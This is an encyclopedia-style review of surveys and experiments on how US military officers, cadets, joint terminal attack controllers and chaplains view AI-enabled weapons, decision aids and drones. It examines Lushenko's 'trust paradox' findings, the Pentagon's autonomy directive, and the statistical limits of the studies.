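# Surveys of US military officers and cadets on AI-enabled weapons and decision aids

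## Who has been surveyed and what they were asked

Since 2023, a handful of researchers have asked American military officers, and students training to become officers, what they think of artificial intelligence in war. Some questions concern weapons that use AI to find or strike targets, and others concern software that advises a person who then decides. Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, conducted most of the surveys. The samples are small and were not drawn to represent the armed forces as a whole, but there is little other evidence. Researchers had studied public attitudes toward driverless cars and police surveillance before anyone ran an experiment on how senior officers regard AI, even though officers test these systems, field them and answer for what happens.

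### Senior officers and cadets

A war college is a graduate school for mid-career officers. The Army runs one at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and the Navy runs one at Newport, Rhode Island. Most students are field-grade officers (majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, or lieutenant commanders, commanders and captains in the Navy). They have usually served well over a decade and have commanded units or worked on senior staffs.

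Researchers are interested in war college students because the military will draw its generals and admirals from this pool, as Lushenko points out in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The services select these students specially, but most never reach those ranks. Surveying them is still the closest a researcher can get to surveying future generals and admirals.

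Cadets are just starting their military careers. The US Military Academy at West Point is the Army's four-year undergraduate college, and its graduates all become second lieutenants. Cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) work toward the same rank by taking military courses and training while they study for an ordinary degree at a civilian university. A new lieutenant typically leads a platoon of a few dozen soldiers, so cadets stand in for the junior leaders who will soon work with these systems directly.

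In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) defend surveying West Point cadets on the grounds that the Army overwhelmingly selects its leaders from the academy's graduates, that the cadets receive training specific to AI, and that basic training already sets them apart from civilians. The first reason is the weakest, because a cadet of 2025 is decades away from senior command and ROTC supplies more of the Army's new lieutenants than West Point does. The cadets do receive AI training, but it may make them untypical even of other cadets, since West Point built its whole 2024–2025 academic year around the theme "The Human and the Machine".

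The researchers also recruited the two groups differently. Lushenko says his war college officers are a convenience sample and do not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy. Kahn and her co-authors recruited through a compulsory international relations course, so their invitations reached cadets from every field of study. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and 236 of them (44.6%) finished the survey.

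### Weapons and decision aids

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon system that uses AI to help find, select or strike targets. For example, an operator might launch a drone towards a stretch of road, where its onboard software recognises an enemy tank and steers the drone into it.

A decision aid, also called a decision-support system, is software that analyses information and recommends an identification, a target or a course of action to a person who decides. For example, a program might scan satellite images, flag one shape as a probable missile launcher and alert an officer. The program does not fire weapons itself, and the officer can order a strike or reject the recommendation.

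The best-known American decision aid is the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and pooled sensor data to help staff identify targets. A book by the journalist Katrina Manson, discussed in Just Security, traces its use in US targeting back to at least 2019 and the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to run targeting with twenty people at a level that Kahn and colleagues describe as comparable to that of a cell of more than two thousand in the Iraq war.

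During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and American forces struck thousands of targets in a short time. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made Maven a formal program of record, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's budget and plans. Whether officers trust such software, or defer to it too readily, was a fairly abstract question when the first of these surveys went out, but it is now a practical one.

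Some analysts think the distinction between weapons and decision aids is already breaking down. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, whatever drone or missile carries out the order. Its authors expect such software to run without a human operator soon.

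The survey literature also blurs the line between battlefield and strategic uses of AI. In the Modern War Institute article, Lushenko describes his October 2023 experiment as a study of officers' trust in AI-enhanced technologies on the battlefield. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) presents an experiment from the same month and the same two colleges as evidence about AI in strategic-level decision-making, the deliberations in which leaders debate whether to use force at all. Lushenko argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, since the same people have to connect tactics to strategy. That may be true, but a colonel who would trust a drone to recognise a tank might not trust software that advises a president on escalation, so it helps to check which use a given question covered.

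### The loop, and Directive 3000.09

Military writers describe human control in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the drone on the road waits for an operator to confirm the tank. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene, so the drone attacks unless the operator calls it off. With a human off the loop, the system acts without supervision.

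Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, classifies weapons by who selects the target, which is a slightly different test. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even though nobody approves anything after launch.

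These categories match the loop terms only roughly, and writers mix them up. Lushenko uses semi-autonomous drones as his example of a human on the loop, although the directive's definition of "semi-autonomous" is closer to a human in the loop. Just Security complained in July 2026 that people routinely conflate all these terms. Officers who know the directive may therefore take a survey's wording to mean tighter human control than the researcher intended.

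The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It does not require a human to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. The services must test the weapons in realistic conditions and train the operators, and the controls must be easy for them to understand.

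Before formal development, most new autonomous weapons also need approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar group of three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed uncrewed vehicles by firing at materiel such as incoming missiles, and systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

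The directive covers only weapons, so on a plain reading it excludes a decision aid such as Maven, no matter how much the aid shapes what a commander decides to hit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House draft of the annual defense bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force.

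The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell around 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, and whether it has been published since then is unconfirmed. The January 2023 text was in force when the officers and cadets surveyed in 2023 and 2025 gave their answers, so the update matters less than that text for interpreting them.

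On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operating capability. Some of the officers who attended the war colleges in 2023 are now senior enough to help run it.

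### Trust, support and the survey experiment

The services worry about trust because operators who distrust a system will ignore it or keep overriding it, losing the speed it was supposed to provide, while operators who trust it too much will pass its mistakes along. On the need for trust, Lushenko quotes Robert Ashley, a retired lieutenant general who once led the Defense Intelligence Agency: "Trust remains essential." The June 2026 memorandum addresses the same worry by ordering agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, and by giving officials 120 days to set up a curriculum that teaches personnel what current AI can and cannot do.

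In the surveys, trust means only the belief that a system will reliably perform as expected. Lushenko, drawing on behavioral economics, defines it as a decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will perform this way. He deliberately excludes whether the respondent thinks the use is legitimate or right. He measured trust by having officers read about a system and rate their trust in partnering with it from 1 ("strongly distrust") to 5 ("strongly trust").

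The survey measures something different from that definition, because respondents don't decide whether to use anything. Each officer picks a number based on what "trust" means to them, which may well include the legal and moral doubts that the definition sets aside. The answer may also reflect what the officer thinks a good officer ought to say. Lushenko concedes that this social pressure is likely to be strong in an organisation where leaders set the tone.

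Support, which is rated separately, means approval of adopting or using a system. A colonel could, without contradiction, doubt that a new target-recognition program works well and still want the Army to field it, perhaps because a rival army has one.

Kahn and her co-authors measured behavior rather than stated attitudes. Each cadet tried to identify a target in a hypothetical military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then reconsider. This let the researchers check for both over-reliance on the algorithm (automation bias) and needless rejection of its advice. A changed answer is stronger evidence than a rating, though the cadets were still taking a twelve-minute survey with no lives at stake.

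Most of these studies are survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a scenario. In a simple hypothetical example, half of a group of officers read about a drone that strikes targets while a person supervises it, and the other half read the same text except that the drone has no supervision. All of them then rate their trust in the drone from 1 to 5. Because the versions are assigned at random, the two halves should be similar in age, rank and temperament, apart from chance differences. If the first half averages 3.5 and the second 2.8, the best explanation for the gap is the difference in supervision.

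Randomly varying whether officers are asked about supervised or unsupervised drones shows how supervision affects their answers. In an ordinary poll, if the officers who like supervised drones also happen to be older, the effect of supervision can't be separated from the effect of age. However, randomisation shows the effect only among the officers surveyed, and a hundred war college students are not a representative sample of the American military.

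### The studies

In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald published a forerunner of this work, a *Foreign Affairs* article about troops' trust in drones rather than AI. It drew on the views of joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers, who direct air strikes and other fire in support of ground forces. Lushenko's war college studies followed in October 2023, and the next month he extended his experiment to ROTC cadets. In 2024 he and the philosopher Robert Sparrow published a study of cadets' attitudes. The West Point experiment came in May 2025. One of the war college studies and the ROTC study are conjoint experiments, survey experiments that vary many features of a system at once.

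| Study | Fielded | Who answered | Design | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macdonald and Schneider | Published 2017 | US troops who direct air strikes and other fire for ground forces | Survey | Preference between crewed aircraft and drones |
| Lushenko, five-group study | October 2023 | Officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges | Survey experiment with five groups | Trust and support, as separate ratings |
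| Lushenko, conjoint study | October 2023 | Nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges | Conjoint experiment, nine scenarios per officer | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
| Lushenko, for the Modern War Institute | November 2023 | Nearly 500 ROTC cadets across the United States | Extension of the conjoint experiment | Trust in partnering with the technology |
| Lushenko and Sparrow | Published 2024 | Cadets training to become US officers | Survey | Attitudes to AI in war |
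| Kahn and colleagues | May 2025 | 236 West Point cadets, set beside 702 members of the public in nine countries | Survey experiment with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst | Whether respondents change a target identification after advice |

The conjoint studies are sometimes cited with over 800 observations for the officers and over 4,000 for the cadets, much larger numbers than the people surveyed. Those observations are individual ratings, and each officer rated nine scenarios. Nine ratings from one officer carry less information than one rating from each of nine officers, so the number of people is the better guide to how widely a result might hold.

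The survey dates matter as much as the numbers. The war college officers answered more than two years before the Iran war, when few of them could have seen an AI system help run a large air campaign.

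## Earlier surveys on trust in drones

The AI surveys grew partly out of older research on drones. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko begins his account of military trust in AI with Schneider and Macdonald's 2017 *Foreign Affairs* article, which reported that troops in danger preferred aircraft with a pilot on board. The drones were mainly Predators and Reapers, which crews flew remotely, often from another continent, and a person fired every weapon. The article was therefore about soldiers' trust in distant people working through a machine, which may not carry over to AI.

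### Calling in an air strike

Ground troops under attack can ask for close air support, meaning air strikes on enemies near friendly forces. A joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) is trained and authorized to direct these strikes. The controller moves with the ground unit, tells the aircrew by radio where the enemy and friendly troops are, and clears the aircraft to attack. An error at any of these steps can kill friendly troops.

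A joint fires observer watches the battlefield for the controller and passes on targeting information, but cannot direct the final attack. When a Reaper is overhead, the controller still talks to a human crew, but the crew is not in the aircraft.

### What the controllers preferred

Schneider and Macdonald (2016), in *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*, describe about 500 surveys and interviews with controllers and observers from the Army, Navy, Air Force, and Marines. In a later account, they put the number at roughly 450. They conducted the research from 2014 to early 2015, recruiting at bases across the country and through veterans' groups, commanders, and controllers' social media pages. They used snowball sampling, in which existing respondents lead researchers to new ones.

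Each respondent chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in several hypothetical scenarios that raised the risk to the aircrew, troops on the ground, the mission or civilians. People usually defend drones only by pointing out that there is no pilot to lose. A survey of the American public by the same two researchers, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published in 2016, also treats the other risks as separate considerations.

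When both the aircrew and the ground troops faced high risk, 63% of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft. Almost 90% did when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. The first figure may be lower because of the danger to the pilot. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10 than ten remotely piloted aircraft. The A-10 is a slow, heavily armed aircraft built for close air support.

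Many respondents also named a favourite aircraft in a comment box, without being asked. Of more than 100 such comments, 48% named the A-10 and 13% the AC-130 gunship. Some controllers praised the A-10's gun and its ability to stay overhead, but the controllers talked mostly about pilots. They wanted what they called a "warm fuzzy", the reassurance of dealing with someone who shared some of their danger and whose main job was supporting troops.

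Only the first of those two wishes is an objection to drones themselves. One controller told the researchers that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform", but he was comparing A-10 pilots with pilots of other crewed jets, who practise close air support less. Drone crews could, in principle, specialise in close air support too.

### Confidence and trust

In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), their reply to critics, Macdonald and Schneider define confidence as the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can effectively complete a mission, and trust as the willingness to use it for that mission. A controller might be sure that a Reaper could destroy a machine-gun position and still refuse to call one in with friendly troops fifty metres away. Macdonald and Schneider expected confidence to turn into trust once it was high enough, but could not find the point at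 which this happens.

In Lushenko's later surveys, "trust" refers to whether a system will perform reliably, which is closer to what Macdonald and Schneider call confidence. Their "trust" is closer to his "support", although an officer can support buying a system without being willing to risk a platoon's lives on it. In Macdonald and Schneider's terms, the trust paradox, in which officers support AI more than they trust it, would be roughly willingness without confidence. They had expected confidence to come before willingness.

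The drone survey didn't measure willingness directly either. Someone who prefers an A-10 may still be willing to use a Reaper when no A-10 is available, and much of the argument that followed was about this difference between preference and willingness.

### The dispute of 2018

Askonas and Howard (2018) argued in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* that the great majority of controllers and observers probably had little or no experience of close air support from drones. Howard, who had been a controller in Iraq, had directed both drones and manned aircraft. Before about 2010, they wrote, there were too few armed drones outside special operations for most controllers to have used one, and the Marines' own aviation units still had none. They thought that controllers judged any aircraft by its capabilities and its crew's skill, and that distrust would therefore fade with practice.

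They also questioned whether the record justified the fear of friendly fire. They found one documented case of a drone hitting US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and dozens involving crewed aircraft. They conceded that the comparison was inexact because there were many more crewed aircraft.

Macdonald and Schneider answered that they had aimed to explain the controllers' perceptions, accurate or not. They had also tested for experience and found that neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor having directed an armed drone in combat made a statistically significant difference to preferences.

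On average, respondents had done only 20% of their strike control with drones. Those above that average liked drones slightly more, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 31% of the time (p = 0.308). Respondents who had more contact than average with drone crews were about twice as likely to prefer drones, and also about twice as likely to have no preference. That difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.1146).

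These tests don't refute the inexperience argument. With so few heavy users in the sample, they could easily have missed a real effect of experience, and both gaps are in the direction the critics predicted. For security reasons, the researchers also didn't ask who belonged to special operations units, where controllers had used drones the most. But controllers who already liked drones may have sought out their crews, so the link with contact doesn't prove that contact builds trust. Macdonald and Schneider accepted that the preferences could change, and suggested that joint training and more interaction with crews might build trust.

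Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, took the complaints about existing drones more seriously than Askonas and Howard had. In *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), he agreed that a drone pilot sees the battlefield as if through a soda straw, in sharp detail but without the surroundings that a pilot in a cockpit can see. That makes it easier to hit the wrong people. Schneider and Macdonald had written that better drones would not solve the trust problem, but Scharre thought they could solve much of it and that troops would learn to trust drones. A survey finished in 2015 couldn't show whether his forecast was right.

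*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), the longest reply, came out in April and had nine writers, including Predator, Reaper and Gray Eagle pilots. It objected that the sample should not have included observers, because they don't direct strikes. Around half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft, which undercut the researchers' reason for choosing controllers as a neutral group. Snowball sampling also tends to recruit friends who think alike. These are serious problems with treating the 63% and 90% as figures for all American controllers.

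The crews mainly cited what controllers had done in combat. During the fight against the Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them. Around Manbij in Syria, Predators and Reapers fired over 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out roughly 40% of coalition strikes. A Hellfire has a small warhead, so in a crowded city it could be safer than the bombs that fighter jets usually carried.

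This is strong evidence against controllers being unwilling to use drones, which is how Macdonald and Schneider define distrust. It is weaker evidence of what they would have preferred with a free choice, because controllers use what is available and suitable. Most of these strikes also came after the survey closed, so attitudes may have changed by then. The fighters nearest the enemy in Sirte and Manbij were mostly local allies, whereas the survey scenarios put the respondents' own lives in danger.

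Anderson and colleagues also pointed out that a controller talking to a Reaper crew is dealing with people, just as when talking to a fighter pilot. They therefore thought the survey could not support broad claims about human-machine teams. That seems right, and it limits the use of the drone results as early evidence of attitudes to AI.

### Evidence since the dispute

The full study later appeared as a journal article, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*. Anderson and colleagues had offered to repeat the survey with instructors and other elite controllers if the questionnaire proved suitable, but no repeat seems to have been published. Later evidence is mostly about drone use.

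American soldiers now work with far more drones than they did in 2015. *How Ukraine's Drone War Is Forcing the U.S. Army to Rewrite Its Battle Doctrine* (2025) reports that a single brigade of the 10th Mountain Division took 144 experimental drones to an exercise in Germany that January. Its commander said no unit had ever brought so many to a combat training center. This fits Scharre's forecast, but commanders decide what a brigade takes to an exercise, so the number of drones doesn't measure soldiers' trust in them. These drones were also mainly for reconnaissance and finding targets. A soldier may welcome a small reconnaissance drone and still want a crewed aircraft overhead when the enemy is fifty metres away.

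The kind of drone used in war has also changed. The Hoover Institution, introducing Schneider and Macdonald's 2025 book *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, says the picture of expensive drones flown from across the globe is out of date, given the cheap quadcopters, mines and missiles of recent wars. The choice between a Reaper and an A-10 is now a small part of the study of trust in drones.

The Army's own researchers may offer a more direct test. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events involving armed drones, armed four-legged robots and AI planning software. At several events they gave out trust questionnaires before training, after training and after use, which could show whether soldiers learn to trust a machine. In one live-fire exercise, different groups used drones that performed with varying success until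 all three broke.

Their 2025 paper doesn't report how much the soldiers trusted the systems. When the researchers analysed which answers went together, they concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, in part because some items were confusing or asked two things at once. So it is still unclear whether experience makes troops trust these weapons.

### Army chaplains on drone strikes

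A more recent drone survey was about legitimacy rather than trust. For *Chaplains and the legitimacy of drone warfare*, Lushenko and Carter (2025) surveyed US Army chaplains in February 2024, four months after the war college surveys. Chaplains advise commanders on the morality of using force and counsel the soldiers who operate drones. Lushenko says every Army chaplain had the chance to take part (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast). The survey yielded 283 usable responses. Lushenko and Carter call the sample representative, but it includes only chaplains who chose to answer.

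Each chaplain read one of five short descriptions of US drone strikes on terrorists. Four of them combined two features:

- The targeting standard was either "near certainty", under which commanders expect no civilian casualties, or "reasonable certainty", under which they expect some.
- The location was either a declared theater, with United Nations approval and American troops on the ground, or an undeclared one with neither.

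The fifth description, given to a control group, mentioned neither feature. The chaplains then used five-point scales to rate how legitimate (or rightful) and how legal the strikes were, and how much they supported them.

The control group rated the strikes highly, at about 4.3 for rightfulness and 4.4 for legality. Moving the strikes to an undeclared theater lowered the legality rating by roughly 0.7 points, and the stricter civilian casualty standard did not offset the drop. Because the description changed UN approval and the presence of American troops at the same time, the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

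Strikes in a declared theater under the stricter standard scored highest, about a third of a point above the control group on both rightfulness and legality. According to the study's *Supplemental Information*, this increase shrank and lost statistical significance in a check that used completion times and only 109 responses. In the same check, the drop in legality scores for undeclared theaters grew to about a full point.

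Chaplains rated the strikes they judged most legitimate significantly lower on support than on rightfulness or legality, though they still supported these strikes more than the other kinds. Lushenko calls this gap a "legitimacy paradox". A chaplain could think a strike lawful and right but expect it to do more harm than good.

The answer options may also explain part of the gap. The option below "very legitimate" was "slightly legitimate", while the option below "strongly support" was "support". A chaplain whose approval was firm but not especially strong would probably choose "very legitimate" on the first question and "support" on the second. Those answers would be one point apart even though the chaplain's views were consistent. Lushenko and Carter did not list support among the main outcomes when they preregistered the study, so the finding is best treated as exploratory.

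## Officers who support AI systems they do not trust

Lushenko had found a similar gap in October 2023, four months before he surveyed the chaplains. He asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in a military use of AI and, separately, their support for it. For one kind of use, their support was higher than their trust, which he calls a trust paradox. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) had introduced the term that July in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, a survey of the American public that Lushenko co-wrote.

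The main source for the result of the officer experiment is still *AI and the future of warfare* (Lushenko, 2023), a magazine article published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in late November 2023. The article leaves out details that a journal would normally require, including the number of officers who took part. It is unconfirmed whether a peer-reviewed version of the experiment exists. Lushenko's peer-reviewed 2026 article covers the conjoint experiment, in which officers rated only their trust. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), his journal article with Sparrow, is about cadets.

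### Centaurs, minotaurs, mosaics and singletons

Lushenko sorted military uses of AI by the level of the decision and by whether a human or a machine oversees it. Tactical decisions concern the fighting itself, such as which target to hit first, while strategic decisions concern how a country should use its forces to achieve its aims in a war. He named each of the four combinations of level and oversight.

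Centaur warfare is the tactical use of AI under human oversight. Paul Scharre coined "centaur warfighting" in 2016, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. He expected that teams combining human judgment with a machine's speed and sensors would usually outperform humans or machines alone. One of his examples was a radar-guided Gatling gun that the US military has used since 2010 against incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The gun can destroy targets by itself, but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

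Minotaur warfare is the tactical use of AI under machine oversight. The name comes from *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke 2023), an article in the Army War College's journal. A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, and the two philosophers use it as an image for a team of people directed by an AI. They argue that AI is improving faster at mental work than robots are at physical work. Software can already pick out targets by combining feeds from drones and satellites, but robots struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load shells. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms already decide what to fetch and from where, and people fetch it. The military equivalent is a gun crew that hauls and loads a weapon while an AI chooses the targets and fires.

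Sparrow and Henschke also doubt that humans are really in charge of all the teams now called centaurs. People tend to defer to software that has usually been right, and overruling it may be a mistake if it has data on more of the battlefield than a soldier can see, so its advice starts to work like an order. They suspect that this has already happened with Scharre's Gatling gun. They concede that the contrast between human-led and machine-led teams is overdrawn, and that one team can be both. An AI squad leader, for example, might command soldiers while answering to a human officer.

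Singleton warfare is strategic AI under machine oversight. Lushenko also calls it "AI-general" warfare, because the AI has wide latitude to direct a country's war effort. Sparrow and Henschke also imagined an AI general, as the ultimate minotaur, but said it was not yet feasible. Mosaic warfare is strategic AI under human oversight, in which software predicts the enemy's moves, compares strategies and plans logistics while people keep overall control. Sparrow and Henschke do not use the terms "singleton warfare" or "mosaic warfare".

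Lushenko describes machine oversight in two ways. Following Sparrow and Henschke, he defines minotaur warfare as machines controlling humans in combat. But he introduces machine oversight with "killer robots", weapons that people have little or no control over, even when the weapons choose targets. A platoon taking directions from software is very different from a drone finding targets on its own, and an officer could easily support one and reject the other. The article doesn't reproduce the scenarios, so it is unclear which the officers had in mind. This omission is serious because his main finding is about the minotaur group.

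### The experiment

Lushenko randomly assigned each officer to one of five groups. Four groups each read about an AI-enhanced military technology with a different combination of decision level and type of oversight, and the fifth read a baseline version that specified neither. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

Each officer read only one scenario, so none could compare a supervised system with an unsupervised one and guess which answer the researcher expected. But comparing scenarios therefore meant comparing different people, which requires many respondents.

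The baseline is also not entirely neutral. Officers who read about an unspecified AI technology have to imagine the missing details, and many probably picture something familiar, such as a decision aid with a person in charge. A fall in trust relative to the baseline means that officers trusted the technology in a scenario less than whatever they would otherwise have pictured.

### Trust and support against the baseline

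In his text, Lushenko puts numbers on four of the eight comparisons with the baseline group:

| What the group read about | Label | Trust | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions, human oversight | Centaur | – | – |
| Tactical decisions, machine oversight | Minotaur | – | About 6.5%, probably higher |
| Strategic decisions, human oversight | Mosaic | 10.5% lower | – |
| Strategic decisions, machine oversight | Singleton | 18.8% lower | 18.3% lower |

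Lushenko reports a "change" of around 6.5% in support for minotaur warfare but doesn't say whether support rose or fell. It probably rose, since he says officers supported minotaur warfare more than the other kinds, but a smaller fall than the others would also fit that statement.

Lushenko tested the trust results in two ways. When he compared the groups' average ratings, trust was significantly below the baseline for both singleton and mosaic warfare. But only the singleton result was significant when he estimated how much each scenario changed the probability that an officer would trust the technology, so the mosaic result is suggestive at best. The fall in support for singleton warfare was about as statistically strong as the fall in trust. Lushenko doesn't say whether the 6.5% change for minotaur warfare differed significantly from zero, so it is not an established rise.

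Lushenko concludes that officers "consistently prefer human control" of AI, but his results don't show this very clearly. Trust fell less for mosaic warfare than for singleton warfare, but he reports no direct test of that difference. For tactical decisions, officers even gave the most support to AI under machine oversight.

The results are better evidence that officers distrust AI in strategy. Trust was below the baseline in both strategic groups, and Lushenko does not claim a significant fall in either tactical group. He makes the same point by quoting Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who expects "warbots" to make "incredible combatants, but limited strategists".

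### How large an effect the groups could detect

Lushenko doesn't give the number of respondents, in total or for each group. His conjoint experiment, at the same colleges that month, had nearly 100. If this experiment had about as many, each group had around 20 officers.

By a rough calculation, a study comparing two groups of *n* officers each has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary from person to person. In Kreps and colleagues' public survey, *s* was about 1.16 points on the five-point scale, and it may be similar for officers.

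The percentages seem to be relative to the baseline group's average, as in the public survey, where an 18.73% fall in trust corresponded to a drop of 0.64 points. If the baseline average was 3.5, close to the officers' average trust in the conjoint experiment, then 18.8% is about 0.66 points, 10.5% is 0.37 and 6.5% is 0.23.

| Officers per group | Smallest difference that would be significant at the usual 5% level | Real difference the experiment would detect 80% of the time |
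|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 points (21%) | 1.03 points (29%) |
| 50 | 0.45 points (13%) | 0.65 points (19%) |
| 80 | 0.36 points (10%) | 0.51 points (15%) |

Lushenko reports both falls as statistically significant, but with 20 officers per group, the 18.8% fall would have missed the usual threshold and the 10.5% fall would have missed it by a wide margin. Perhaps the groups were much larger than 20, or the officers' answers varied less than the public's. He may also have used a looser threshold, as he did in the conjoint study, where he accepted results at the 10% level. Even at that level, the mosaic result would have needed about 54 officers per group to be significant.

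The smaller differences are even harder to detect. The gap in trust between mosaic and singleton warfare would be statistically significant at the 5% level only with more than 120 officers per group. A survey would need roughly 400 officers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6.5% rise in support.

If the groups were small, trust probably fell by less than reported. Only unusually large differences reach statistical significance in a small sample, so significant results tend to be overestimates.

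Comparing trust with support takes fewer people than comparing groups of officers, because each officer gave both ratings. An officer who tends to give high scores raises both, so the difference between them is largely unaffected. The trust paradox could therefore be a sound finding even if some comparisons between groups are not.

### The public survey that introduced the paradox

Kreps and colleagues surveyed 1,008 Americans in October 2022, using quotas to match the population on age, gender, race and location. They ran a conjoint experiment in which each scenario combined a use of AI with a degree of autonomy, a level of accuracy and a type of regulator. The uses were driverless cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. For each scenario, respondents rated on two five-point scales how far they agreed that they supported this use of AI and that they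 trusted it.

Support was higher than trust for all five uses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.059 for police surveillance, 0.054 for armed drones and 0.045 for social media moderation, where it was smallest. All the gaps were highly statistically significant but small. The gap for drones was about a fifth of a point on the original scale.

Kreps and colleagues describe the paradox in two ways. One is that people's willingness to use AI is greater than their trust in it. The other, a much stronger claim, is that people support technologies they "do not trust". Their data support the weaker claim. On a scale where 3 is neutral, their reference scenario, a car under human control with 85% accuracy, scored about 3.27 for support and 3.10 for trust, so respondents mildly favoured it and had no strong feelings about trust.

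The gap between support and trust also hardly changed with the amount of autonomy. It was 0.049 for fully autonomous systems, 0.051 for systems that could switch between human and machine control, and 0.052 for systems under full human control. If the gap arose because people back machines they doubt, it should have shrunk when a human was in full control. People may be more willing to say they support something than to say they trust it. Asking the same two questions about a technology without AI, such as an ordinary patrol car, would help test this.

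Kreps and colleagues proposed five reasons for supporting AI without trusting it:

- fear of missing out on what others are using
- a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks
- a belief that AI is an efficient substitute for human work
- optimism that later versions will be safer
- transparency about how the technology works

Kreps and colleagues examined these possible reasons in a second experiment, on drones, cars and social media moderation. Some respondents read about AI that enhances human judgment and others about AI that replaces it, while a control group read one sentence saying that advances in AI had led to new technologies. The researchers analysed the reasons only for social media moderation that replaces human judgment, which had the lowest ratings. All the reasons except transparency helped to account for these low ratings, but about equally for support and for trust, so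 they don't explain why support would be higher than trust. The researchers say that this experiment does not directly study that paradox.

In the second experiment, the pattern was reversed for drones, with trust falling less than support relative to the control group. Ratings were below the control group's for all three technologies, including cars, so some of the fall in officers' trust from their own baseline may likewise come from reading about a specific system instead of AI in general.

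### Where the gap appears among officers

Lushenko finds the paradox among officers mostly in the minotaur warfare group, whose members rated their support significantly higher than their trust. Officers in the singleton group were the most wary, and their trust and support fell by almost the same percentage.

Lushenko reports only average ratings for trust and support, and a gap between two averages doesn't show that any individual officer supports a system they distrust. If every officer rated trust at 3 and support at 4, the gap would be a full point, yet nobody would have expressed distrust. Identifying officers who support systems they distrust would require counting those who gave a 1 or 2 for trust and a 4 or 5 for support. In the conjoint experiment, officers' average trust in fully autonomous systems was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly above the midpoint, so the claim that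 officers don't trust these systems is stronger than the ratings justify, at least for the average officer.

Some officers hold the combination of views that Lushenko describes. One officer in the conjoint experiment told Lushenko, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it was a big part of the military's future.

It is also unclear why the gap is concentrated in the minotaur group. Even if there were no real gap in any of the four groups, there would be nearly a one in five chance that at least one would show a gap significant at the 5% level. The public survey makes chance alone a less likely explanation, but it found a gap of about the same size in every group. The officers may have the same general tendency, which by chance appeared most strongly in one group.

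Lushenko asks whether officers who support tactical AI they don't trust might also support giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He grants that the idea may seem outlandish and needs far more testing. His experiment varied only the level of decision and the type of oversight, and an officer who would let software aim artillery may have very different views about nuclear weapons.

### Pressure from senior leaders

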